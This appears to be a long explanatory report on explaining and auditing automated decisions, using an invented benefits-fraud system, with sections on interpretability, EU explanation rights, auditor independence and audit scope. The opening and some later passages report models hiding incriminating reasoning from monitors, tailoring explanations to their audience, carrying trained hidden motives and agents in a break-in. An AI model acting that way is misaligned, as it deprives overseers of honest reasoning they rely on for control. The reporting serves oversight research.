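The evidence on newer models is mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's own tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models, but still some. They also report that Google DeepMind found the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, though still legible. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI found this mainly in tests that told the model to evade monitoring, but still concludes that auditors need methods other than reading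 the reasoning.

A model's later explanation of why it did something is also unreliable. In Anthropic's investigation, Mythos 5's answers depended partly on who it was told would read them. The share that acknowledged possible real harm rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note.

### Examining a model's internal workings

With white-box access, an investigator can look for the cause in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The most convincing method is to change the activations and see how the output changes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's earlier research. Claude answered "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, suppressed it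 and put one for California in its place. The model then answered "Sacramento".

This is better evidence than a plausible story, because the test could have failed. It also took a lot of human work for one short question. The researchers found the feature with a substitute model built to imitate Claude, so the explanation depends partly on how well the substitute matches it. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the method is sound in principle but doesn't scale to systems that people use billions of times a day.

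Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a newer method that turns activations into English. One copy of the model converts an activation into a short text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

To test the new tool, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked an automated auditor to find it. The auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool, compared with under 3% with other tools, but it still failed at least 85% of the time.

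The texts can also contain invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the conversation. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that further training does not reduce the rate of such false claims. For Šekrst and Geld, the deeper problem is that a good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. Similarly, a case number lets a clerk fetch the right file without describing its contents.

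Interventions give the method some support. In one experiment, the text for a half-finished couplet mentioned a plan to rhyme on "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", rebuilt the activation from the edited text and used the difference to steer the model. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

The texts suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, and in fewer than 1% of real conversations. Some internal state evidently differs between the two settings, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference might reflect the benchmark's formatting rather than any suspicion.

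For a single disputed benefit claim, re-running the case takes less work than examining the model's internals, and the results are easier to interpret. Internal methods are more useful when an investigator suspects that a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the decision.

### Readable models, validation or explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that developers should build models people can read for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, because trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a rule she later proposed: nobody should use an opaque model for such a decision unless they can prove that no readable model has similar accuracy.

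The rule suits the benefits office fairly well, because much of a claim is dates, addresses and amounts, which a scorecard can handle. But proving that no readable model exists would be nearly impossible, so a workable version of the rule would have the developer build the best scorecard it can, test both models on the same claims and report their error rates. If the scorecard caught 87 frauds a month instead of 90, with the same number of false positives, the office could decide whether catching three more frauds matters more than letting every claimant check her own score. The rule is harder to apply to letters and medical images, where readable models are less developed.

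In medicine, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues would rely more on thorough validation than on explanations of individual predictions. One of their worries is confirmation bias, in which a plausible explanation leads a doctor to trust a prediction too much. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on one of Ghassemi's talks, says that explanations can and should help people audit and monitor systems for flaws and bias.

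The Epic sepsis model supports both parts of this view. Researchers showed its poor performance without explaining any individual alert, and knowing its inputs then helped show why it performed poorly.

However, validation can't replace explanation for the person affected. According to the office's error statement, about 85% of flags fall on honest people, but the woman needs to know about the wage report to show that she is one of them.

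*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers both Rudin and Ghassemi. It argues that explanations of single cases can reveal patterns that a general account misses, and that human experts also give unreliable explanations after the fact. It therefore favours refining and validating post-hoc methods over abandoning them. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) also revisit the criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* and defend the use of explanations in medicine.

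The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing. A caseworker who gives a bad reason can be cross-examined, and other caseworkers won't all make the same mistake, but one faulty system can repeat an error across 10,000 claims a month. The argument for validation is more convincing, because re-running cases can show that an explanation is false. The office would do best to use a readable model where it performs about as well as a less readable one, validate whatever it uses, and treat after-the-fact explanations as possible reasons that someone still has to check.

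### The legal right to an explanation

In the European Union, people sometimes have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. The leading case interpreting this article is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer a €10-a-month contract, and Dun & Bradstreet Austria did not give the customer meaningful information about how it had reached the result.

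*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises what a sufficient explanation contains. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to include a counterfactual, which says how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is not a concise or intelligible explanation.

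Dun & Bradstreet and similar companies can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. They must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that deny access as a general rule when trade secrets are at stake.

The EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for most of the high-risk uses in its Annex III. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must be based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. AlgoSoc, a research programme, explains that this right matters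 only where the GDPR does not already provide one.

The start date is less certain. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but this predates the amendment that postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems to December 2027. Although the official text shows no change to the article itself, its practical effect may still depend on when the high-risk rules begin.

Article 86 could also leave out many of the people the benefits system flags. If a flag only starts a check and payments continue, the 495 honest claimants flagged each month may never receive a decision with legal effects. Even after an accusation, the office might argue that the caseworker relied on the wage report rather than the flag. The GDPR may help some of these claimants, since in the Austrian case it covered a score that one company produced and another acted on.

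The office can avoid these arguments by giving everyone it accuses a full answer. For the disputed claim, the letter might contain the following.

| Part | The office's letter (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| The system's role | A computer system flagged your claim for a check on 12 March. A caseworker then read your file and made the accusation |
| Data used | Your claim form, your address history and your employer's wage report |
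| How the data counted | You had recently moved, and the report showed wages that were not on your form. Neither fact alone would have led to a flag |
| What would have changed the result | The system would not have flagged your claim if the wage report had matched your form |
| Grounds for the accusation | The wage report, which we enclose, and our evidence that you knew your form was wrong |
| How to contest it | Send payslips or any other evidence within 30 days. Someone new to your case will review it |

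The first four parts roughly cover what the court and Article 86 require. The fifth matters most to the claimant because it separates the reason for the flag from the grounds for the accusation. The office should not send the letter if it can't fill in this part.

The claimant can check whether the wage figure is right, but not whether the letter accurately explains why the system flagged her. The system might have flagged her mainly for something the letter leaves out, and she can't run version 3 to find out. To check the letters, someone with access to that version has to re-run a sample of claims and compare the results with what the office sent.

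## Choosing an independent audit team

Auditors who re-run the benefits office's claims may find something that embarrasses the office or the developer. If they hope for more work from either, they have a reason to play it down, and hiring an outside firm does not by itself remove that reason.

It is more useful to treat an auditor's independence as the result of seven decisions than as something the auditor either has or lacks. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that professional codes take the second view. The seven decisions are who selects the auditor, who pays, what other business the auditor does with the organisation, how long the auditor serves, when staff may move between the auditor and the organisation, who can end the contract, and who controls publication.

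### The seven decisions

The organisation under audit usually selects its own auditor. This is quick, and the organisation knows what skills its system needs, but a firm that wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Someone outside the organisation could choose the firm instead. In the invented city, that could be the city's auditor, an official who answers to the council. Choosing a qualified firm by lot goes further, because no firm can then win work by being lenient. For the largest AI companies, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor.

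The audited organisation usually also pays for the audit, which seems fair because its system creates the need for one. The alternatives are a common pool, funded by a levy on everyone who needs an audit, or payment by the people who rely on the result, such as taxpayers, insurers or customers. A pool means the auditor's income doesn't depend on the client's satisfaction, but somebody has to set the fee, and auditors may skip work if it is too low. The fee should never depend on the audit's result, whoever pays it.

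Other business with the developer is a problem because an audit firm may earn more from advising a client than from auditing it. Banning all other business is the simplest rule, but in a young field it could exclude most firms with relevant experience. Requiring only disclosure excludes nobody, but readers can't tell how much a relationship affected the report. A reasonable compromise is to ban related work for a year or two before and after the audit. The firm should never audit controls it helped design. Free computing credits and early access to models should also count as business, since a developer can withdraw them.

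A long term gives the auditor time to learn the system, while a short one limits how close the auditor and client become. The hope of renewal harms the auditor's independence more than the length of the term does. A non-renewable term of about four years would remove that hope and still allow time to learn the system.

Staff who move between the auditor and the developer create a similar problem. An auditor may hope to join the developer soon, or may have recently left it and now be checking former colleagues' work. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions. Long ones would exclude many qualified people where few have the skills and many of those few have worked for the same companies. The office could require a year's wait for the people who lead the audit and bar the others from auditing any work they were once involved in.

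An auditor whom the client can dismiss at will is under pressure even if the client never makes a threat. But the client still needs a remedy if the auditor does poor work. Letting only the person who selected the auditor end the contract, and only with written reasons, protects both sides. An auditor who resigns should also have to give reasons, because an unexplained resignation can hide a dispute over a finding.

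A client that controls publication can suppress an unfavorable report, but it also has a legitimate interest in keeping personal data and exact thresholds private. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and publish redacted versions, but not influence the conclusions. The office could therefore ask for redactions, but the auditor would decide on the wording and publish by a fixed date whatever the result.

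### The Gujarat pollution experiment

A two-year pollution-control experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested several of these choices together. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Each four-person audit team needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to be recertified every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that cost roughly $800 to do properly, so some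 auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers chose about half of them at random and changed the rules for those plants in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
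- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit and the most accurate half about $1,050.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of those plants unannounced, which let the researchers compare the two groups. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

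| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in chimney gases), while the re-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' figures bunched just below the limit, where they would attract little attention, but the re-checked figures did not. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were fabricating data.

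The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The improvement therefore did not depend on better firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old rules, with most of the drop in waste water. This result is less certain than the one on false reports. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

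The dirtiest plants reduced their pollution the most, probably because the regulator punished large violations more harshly. It issued a closure warning or cut off power for more than 70% of readings over ten times the limit, but for fewer than 10% of readings less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but they began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing more work if nobody re-checked their work, and a randomly assigned auditor whose fee was too low would still skip measurements. The researchers tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300.

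In 2012, Gujarat's regulator approved random allocation, fixed fees and re-checks by academic auditors, and it introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study.

### How far the experiment applies to AI

The old system in Gujarat had outside firms, qualified staff, a three-year limit and penalties for false reports, but auditors still falsely reported more than a quarter of readings as compliant. AI audits that rely on the same safeguards could fail in the same way. Duflo and colleagues think the conflict of interest exists in all third-party audit markets, although they caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

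Re-checks also work well for systems whose errors can be counted. Suppose the benefits office's auditor judges 750 claims, and a second team re-judges a random 150 of them. If the auditor had wrongly passed 5% of claims, the second team would almost certainly find at least one of those errors. If the auditor had wrongly passed 1%, the second team would have a 22% chance of finding none. A re-check of this size would therefore expose a careless or dishonest auditor but could miss a slightly lenient one.

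Many questions about general-purpose models can't be settled by a measurement, as a question about pollution levels can. Two competent teams may disagree about whether a company's safeguards against misuse are adequate, and giving the auditor a bonus for agreeing with the second team would then reward conformity rather than accuracy. Here the second team should repeat the tests and check that the report follows from them, but not grade the auditor's opinion.

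Random assignment also needs enough auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of similar plants. If only five firms could audit a frontier developer and two of them did business with it, only three would be left to draw from. Learning a complex client's systems also takes time, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than one year. A draw every four years among three firms would still prevent a developer from dismissing a critical auditor.

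The fall in pollution depended on a regulator with severe penalties. In Illinois, the maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the audit rule covers. Honest audits may therefore do more to inform the public than to change how these companies behave, unless customers or insurers react to the reports.

### The skills the team needs

An independent auditor who can't read the evidence is no use either. Six kinds of knowledge matter for the invented office.

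| Knowledge | What that person would check |
| --- | --- |
| Statistics | Whether enough claims support the stated error rates, overall and for each group |
| Machine learning | Whether version 3 produces the same flags again, and whether the reasons in the letters caused them |
| Security | Whether anyone could have altered the log before the archive received its copy |
| Benefits work | Whether staff treat an honest mistake or a quarterly wage report as proof of fraud |
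| Law | Whether the notices, evidence and data use meet the legal requirements |
| The people affected | Why honest claimants leave letters unanswered or never appeal |

Audit teams can overlook the last kind because it requires no formal qualification. Someone who advises claimants might ask whether the office sends letters to the old addresses of people who have just moved. No test of the model would find that fault. The team should pay such advisers for their time and let them suggest what to test, rather than show them a finished report.

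One person may cover two of these areas, but few firms will cover all six, so Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or consortia. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to assess controls and evidence. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, but the distinction is sound, because an expert in attacking models may never have checked whether a company made its promised fixes. Desai cites a service that combines both kinds of work, offered jointly by the accountants' body AICPA and the AI Underwriting Company. It pairs an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

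### What internal audit can and cannot replace

Internal auditors know the organisation's software and staff, can see the logs without a special contract, and can check every week rather than once a year. In the benefits office, they could run the planted test cases, compare the log with the mailroom's register and make sure staff fix known faults, all more quickly and cheaply than an outside team could.

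Internal auditors can't give outsiders much reason to believe their results, because their careers depend on the organisation and their managers may be responsible for the fault. Having them report to the council instead of the head of fraud checks would reduce this problem but not remove it. An external auditor can save time by using their work, if the external auditor repeats a sample of it.

An outside firm can be less independent than an internal team. A firm selected and paid by the head of fraud checks, who can also dismiss it, may be under more pressure than an internal auditor who has a secure job and reports to the council. Until the city can arrange proper external appointments, a protected internal auditor may be a better use of its money.

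### Existing rules compared

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The yearly audits start in January 2028.

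Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires yearly audits of very large online platforms and search engines. Many of these use AI to rank and moderate content, though most are not AI developers. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 is a standard for bodies that certify AI management systems (an organisation's policies and processes for handling AI). It adds to the general standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, whose rules appear in the table.

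| | Illinois Act | DSA, Article 37 | ISO/IEC 42006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who needs an audit | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Organisations that want a certificate |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the company meets its duties under the DSA | Whether the management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 |
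| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The company, at its own expense | The organisation |
| Other ties | No financial interest in the developer | No related non-audit services for 12 months before and after; no fee that depends on the result | No consultancy for the client; a two-year gap is the usual safeguard after earlier work |
| Length of service | An audit every year | An audit every year, for at most ten years in a row | A three-year cycle with yearly visits |
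| Skills | A "qualified" auditor | Proven expertise in risk management and technical competence | Competence in AI and in auditing management systems |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The company publishes the report within three months of receiving it and may remove confidential parts | The report stays confidential; outsiders can confirm the certificate's status and scope |

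The Illinois entries on financial interest, qualifications and publication come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, but the statute's exact wording matters. Read strictly, "no financial interest" would rule out even the auditor's fee, which the law must allow in some form because the developer has to retain the auditor. A narrow reading would forbid owning shares in the developer but allow a large consulting contract with it. The law creates no private right to sue, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so members of the public can't ask a court to decide which reading is correct.

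The DSA has the most precise rules on auditors' other business and fees, but it lets a company keep an auditor of its own choice for as long as ten years. ISO/IEC 42006 is strict about consultancy. However, a certificate covers an organisation's processes and doesn't show how often its system makes mistakes, so the benefits office could hold one and still accuse hundreds of honest people.

All three let the audited organisation hire the auditor, the arrangement that the Gujarat experiment replaced. Their audits may not be as bad as Gujarat's, because large audit firms have more reputation to lose, and regulators in Illinois and Brussels may read the reports more closely than Gujarat's regulator, whose reviews were mostly a formality. But Duflo and colleagues note that recent American experience with concentrated audit markets gives little reason to rely on reputation without oversight.

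### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement will put auditors into the largest AI companies before the Illinois audits begin. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
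- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord itself set no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed in December to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026. They set no date for finishing the audits. The pledges remain voluntary, and President Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves.

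The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could hire a team with no other ties to it and full freedom to publish, while another could hire its own security consultants for two weeks.

The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will check them. An auditor hired before the standards are in place may help write them and then audit its own advice. The companies could avoid this by having the auditor comment only in writing and publishing the comments. They could also adopt the DSA's rules on fees and related services without waiting for a new law.

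### Grading independence in three parts

Even an auditor with no ties to the client can fail because its tools share the client's weaknesses. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed giving audits of AI agents three separate grades, each from 0 to 3.

| Grade | The auditor's organisation | The auditor's AI tools | The evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest (0) | The organisation reviews itself | Rest on the same model as the audited system | The agent's own account |
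| Highest (3) | Another party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access | The check uses no trained model, as when a person repeats it | Records that nobody could have fabricated even at the moment of writing |

A separate firm that the client pays gets a 2 for organisation. Evidence gets a 1 if the AI provider controls the logs, and a 2 if an outside witness would notice any later change to them. The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades, because strength in one area can't make up for a failure in another.

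The grade for tools is the newest part. Suppose that an AI system and the AI tool auditing it each miss a proportion p of faults, and that ρ measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both miss a fault is then

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two tools each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 1% of faults escape both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, 5.5% escape. If ρ is 1, 10% escape, and the second tool adds nothing. Adding more tools of the same kind helps little, because n of them are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, ten tools are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine language models from seven model families, acting as judges, were worth roughly two independent votes, so choosing a tool from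 a different company does not guarantee independence.

Suppose the invented office hires the auditor itself, which scores a 2, and copies its log to the archive every night, which scores roughly a 2. If the auditor checks the letter summaries for omissions with the same language model that wrote them, the tools score a 0, and so does the whole audit. If people re-read a sample of letters instead, that check scores a 3 for tools, and the overall grade rises to 2.

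Taking the lowest grade can be too harsh. A poor tool for checking summaries doesn't make an error rate that caseworkers established by hand less reliable, so the auditor should give the three grades for each main conclusion. Ghanem and Al-Bander also accept that a model that only scores applications for a human to decide needs no more than a conventional audit. For the office's fraud flags, the grade for tools matters only where the auditor relies on AI.

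No one has yet shown that higher grades lead to more accurate audits. In one calculation, an ordinary internal audit of an agent, using a second agent from the same model family and the provider's own logs, revealed only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have seen. That figure rests on two assumed values, including that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, so it illustrates how badly shared weaknesses could damage an audit but is not a measured failure rate. The grades also don't cover whether the auditor asked the right questions. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that a badly designed audit can earn a high grade for findings that are well supported but irrelevant.

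### Shortages, false credibility and small firms

A fair criticism of mandatory audits is that too few people can do them, at least for frontier models, where AI companies compete for the same specialists. The shortage is much less serious for a benefits system, because auditing one requires a statistician, an engineer and an experienced caseworker more than a leading AI researcher. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered for the experiment than the researchers could use, partly because it paid properly. Higher fees can draw existing experts into auditing within months, but training new ones takes years. Illinois has eased the shortage by requiring audits only of very large developers and delaying them until 2028. Governments could also license auditors in stages, starting with those qualified for narrower work.

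One objection to audits is that a bad one can be worse than none if people trust it. Anyone who believed the reports from Gujarat's old system would have thought that nearly all plants met the particulate limit, when most did not. The regulator knew the reports were unreliable and mostly ignored them, but an AI company's customers might not know this about its audits. Desai warns that they could mistake a favourable finding on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system. The objection is convincing against audits in which the client picks the auditor, sets the questions and controls the report. It is much weaker against audits with random re-checks, because those measure the auditor's accuracy. If a city can't afford re-checks, it should call the work a review and publish what the review left out.

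Audits burden small firms more partly because of sample size. Judging a sample of 750 claims at 40 minutes each takes 500 hours. An office that handles a tenth as many claims as a larger one would need nearly as large a sample for the same precision, so it would pay almost ten times as much per claim handled. Desai, who has a stake in a wide market for assurance, also worries that high costs would exclude smaller developers, and wants requirements to match the risk.

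Exempting every small organisation would be a mistake, because a small office can wrongly accuse people too. Offices that use the same version of the same software could share one audit of the model and pay separately only to check their own claims and procedures. A small office could also accept a wider margin of error. Checking 190 claims instead of 750 doubles the margin around a 2% error rate from one percentage point to two, but is still enough to detect a serious failure, at about a quarter of the cost. The Gujarat plants were also small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million in capital investment, and the estimated benefits there still exceeded the costs.

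### A checklist for the engagement letter

The engagement letter is the contract between the auditor and whoever appoints it. In the invented city, a separate schedule sets out how much access the auditor has, and the letter settles the following points.

| Point | What the letter says (invented) |
| --- | --- |
| Selection | The city's auditor draws the firm by lot from those that have the required skills and no disqualifying ties |
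| Fee | The council pays a fixed fee that covers the planned work. No part of it depends on the result |
| Other business | The firm lists all income, free services and computing credits from the office or the developer in the past two years. It has done no work on this system and accepts none for two years afterwards |
| Term | Four years, with no renewal |
| Staff moves | Nobody who worked for the office or the developer in the past year may lead the audit, and nobody who leads it may join either within a year of its end |
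| Ending the contract | Only the city's auditor can end it, for written reasons that go to the council. If the firm resigns, it gives the council its reasons |
| Team | The letter names the person responsible for each of the six kinds of knowledge |
| AI tools | The firm lists every model it uses. People repeat a sample of any check in which its tool and the audited system share a model family |
| Internal audit | The firm may use the office's internal checks only after repeating a sample of them |
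| Re-checks | A second team, which the city's auditor appoints, judges a random 20% of the claims again without seeing the firm's answers |
| Corrections | The office has ten working days to point out factual errors. The firm decides whether to change the report and keeps a record of each request |
| Publication | The firm publishes a summary within 30 days of finishing, whatever the result, and marks every redaction |

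## Setting the scope of the audit and the auditor's access

The invented city's engagement letter specifies the audit firm, the fee and the publication date, but not what the firm will examine or what it may see. If the scope or access is too narrow, even a competent and independent auditor can reach a useless conclusion.

### A model, a system or an organisation

An audit can cover the model, the system or the organisation. In the benefits office, the model is version 3. The system also includes the case-management software, the caseworkers and the letters they send. The organisation includes the managers who set the threshold, the contract with the developer and every other use the office makes of the flags.

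A narrow scope can produce a conclusion that is true but misleading. Suppose the office has a northern and a southern branch, each with about 5,000 honest claims a month, and version 3 flags 5% of them at both. An auditor who examined only the model would correctly report that it treats the branches alike. But caseworkers in the north wrongly accuse 4% of the honest people flagged, or 10 a month, while caseworkers in the understaffed southern branch wrongly accuse 40%, or 100 a month. Testing the model alone would not reveal that honest claimants in the south are ten times as likely to be accused.

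An auditor of the whole system would find the difference by comparing the two branches' accusations. An auditor of the organisation would also ask why managers left the south short of staff, and might discover that the housing department receives the list of flags.

Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge the overall risk from one part of it. They want auditors of AI companies to examine computing hardware, management and internal uses of AI as well as the products on sale. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their argument. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed that model.

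Some faults are in the controls around a model. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and keeping them secure, and found several new vulnerabilities.

With the same number of hours, a wider scope leaves less time for each part of an audit. If the office's auditor has only enough hours to judge 750 claims, it would have to judge fewer to review security and contracts as well. A narrow audit can be the better choice if its readers know how narrow it is. METR's *Summary of our gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) states that the review's scope was intentionally narrow. METR reviewed the experiments in which OpenAI tried to make its model gpt-oss-120b dangerous before releasing it, and OpenAI's guidelines determined which recommendations were in scope. METR made 17 recommendations. Someone who heard only that METR had reviewed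 gpt-oss might wrongly conclude that METR had judged the model safe.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that the largest AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify. She also writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. An auditor who may only verify these companies' claims will have little to do, so the scope should also let the auditor pose questions.

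### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how much of an audit's conclusion depends on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to make this explicit.

| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information that the company supplies | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
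| AAL-2 | Risks across the company too, with more non-public information | Less of what the company states | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, closely enough to rule out major deception by the company | Nothing that could hide such deception | Not yet feasible |

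The top level is hard to reach because an auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. The benefits office has a mailroom register, so its auditor can count the claims that never reached the log. An AI company has no comparable outside count of the models it has trained or the agents it is running, so an auditor could check every record the company offers and still not know about a model the company left out.

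These proposed levels describe how an auditor worked, not how often such audits turn out to be right. They are still useful to a buyer or a regulator, because a statement that a company's safeguards work means much less at AAL-1, where the company may have supplied the test results, than at AAL-2.

### Kinds of access

With black-box access, the auditor of the benefits system can submit claims and see which ones version 3 flags. Grey-box access adds some intermediate information, such as the score behind each flag or the probability that a language model gave to each word. White-box access extends to the model's weights and activations.

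The version of the model that the auditor gets also matters. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. An auditor needs a version without the usual safeguards to find out what a model can do, because a refusal conceals whether the model could have completed the task.

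Other evidence lies outside the model. Training data can show that the model learned from the developer's test cases, which would inflate its test scores. It could also show that the office's model learned from old accusations that caseworkers never checked. Internal documents record what managers knew and when.

Staff interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down. A caseworker might mention that four colleagues share one login, which would make the log's record of who cleared each flag useless. Interviews are cheap, but they work only if staff can speak without their manager in the room.

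### Access, queries and computing power

Companies and auditors argue mostly about access, but an auditor can also run short of queries or computing power. Goyal and colleagues varied all three in simulated audits, using a small neural network, which they call a probe, as the auditor. They trained the probe on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones, running every combination of access, queries and computing power 64 times.

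The probe first received the model's final answer, then also its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. It received the layer nearest the output first. Computing power meant the size of the probe.

| | Fairness gaps | Substituted responses | Lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | How far do average predictions differ between two groups? | Is this the model's real response to the query? | Is the reply a lie? |
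| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
| Number of queries | From 4 to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and computing power | Access | Access to one hidden layer |

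For fairness gaps, a larger probe reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points. Once the probe was reasonably large, more queries reduced the error by 4 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. An auditor who wants to know whether version 3 flags one neighbourhood more often should ask for more claims rather than for the weights. To find out whether it *wrongly* flags that neighbourhood more often, the auditor also needs claims that someone has checked. This simulation did not cover that.

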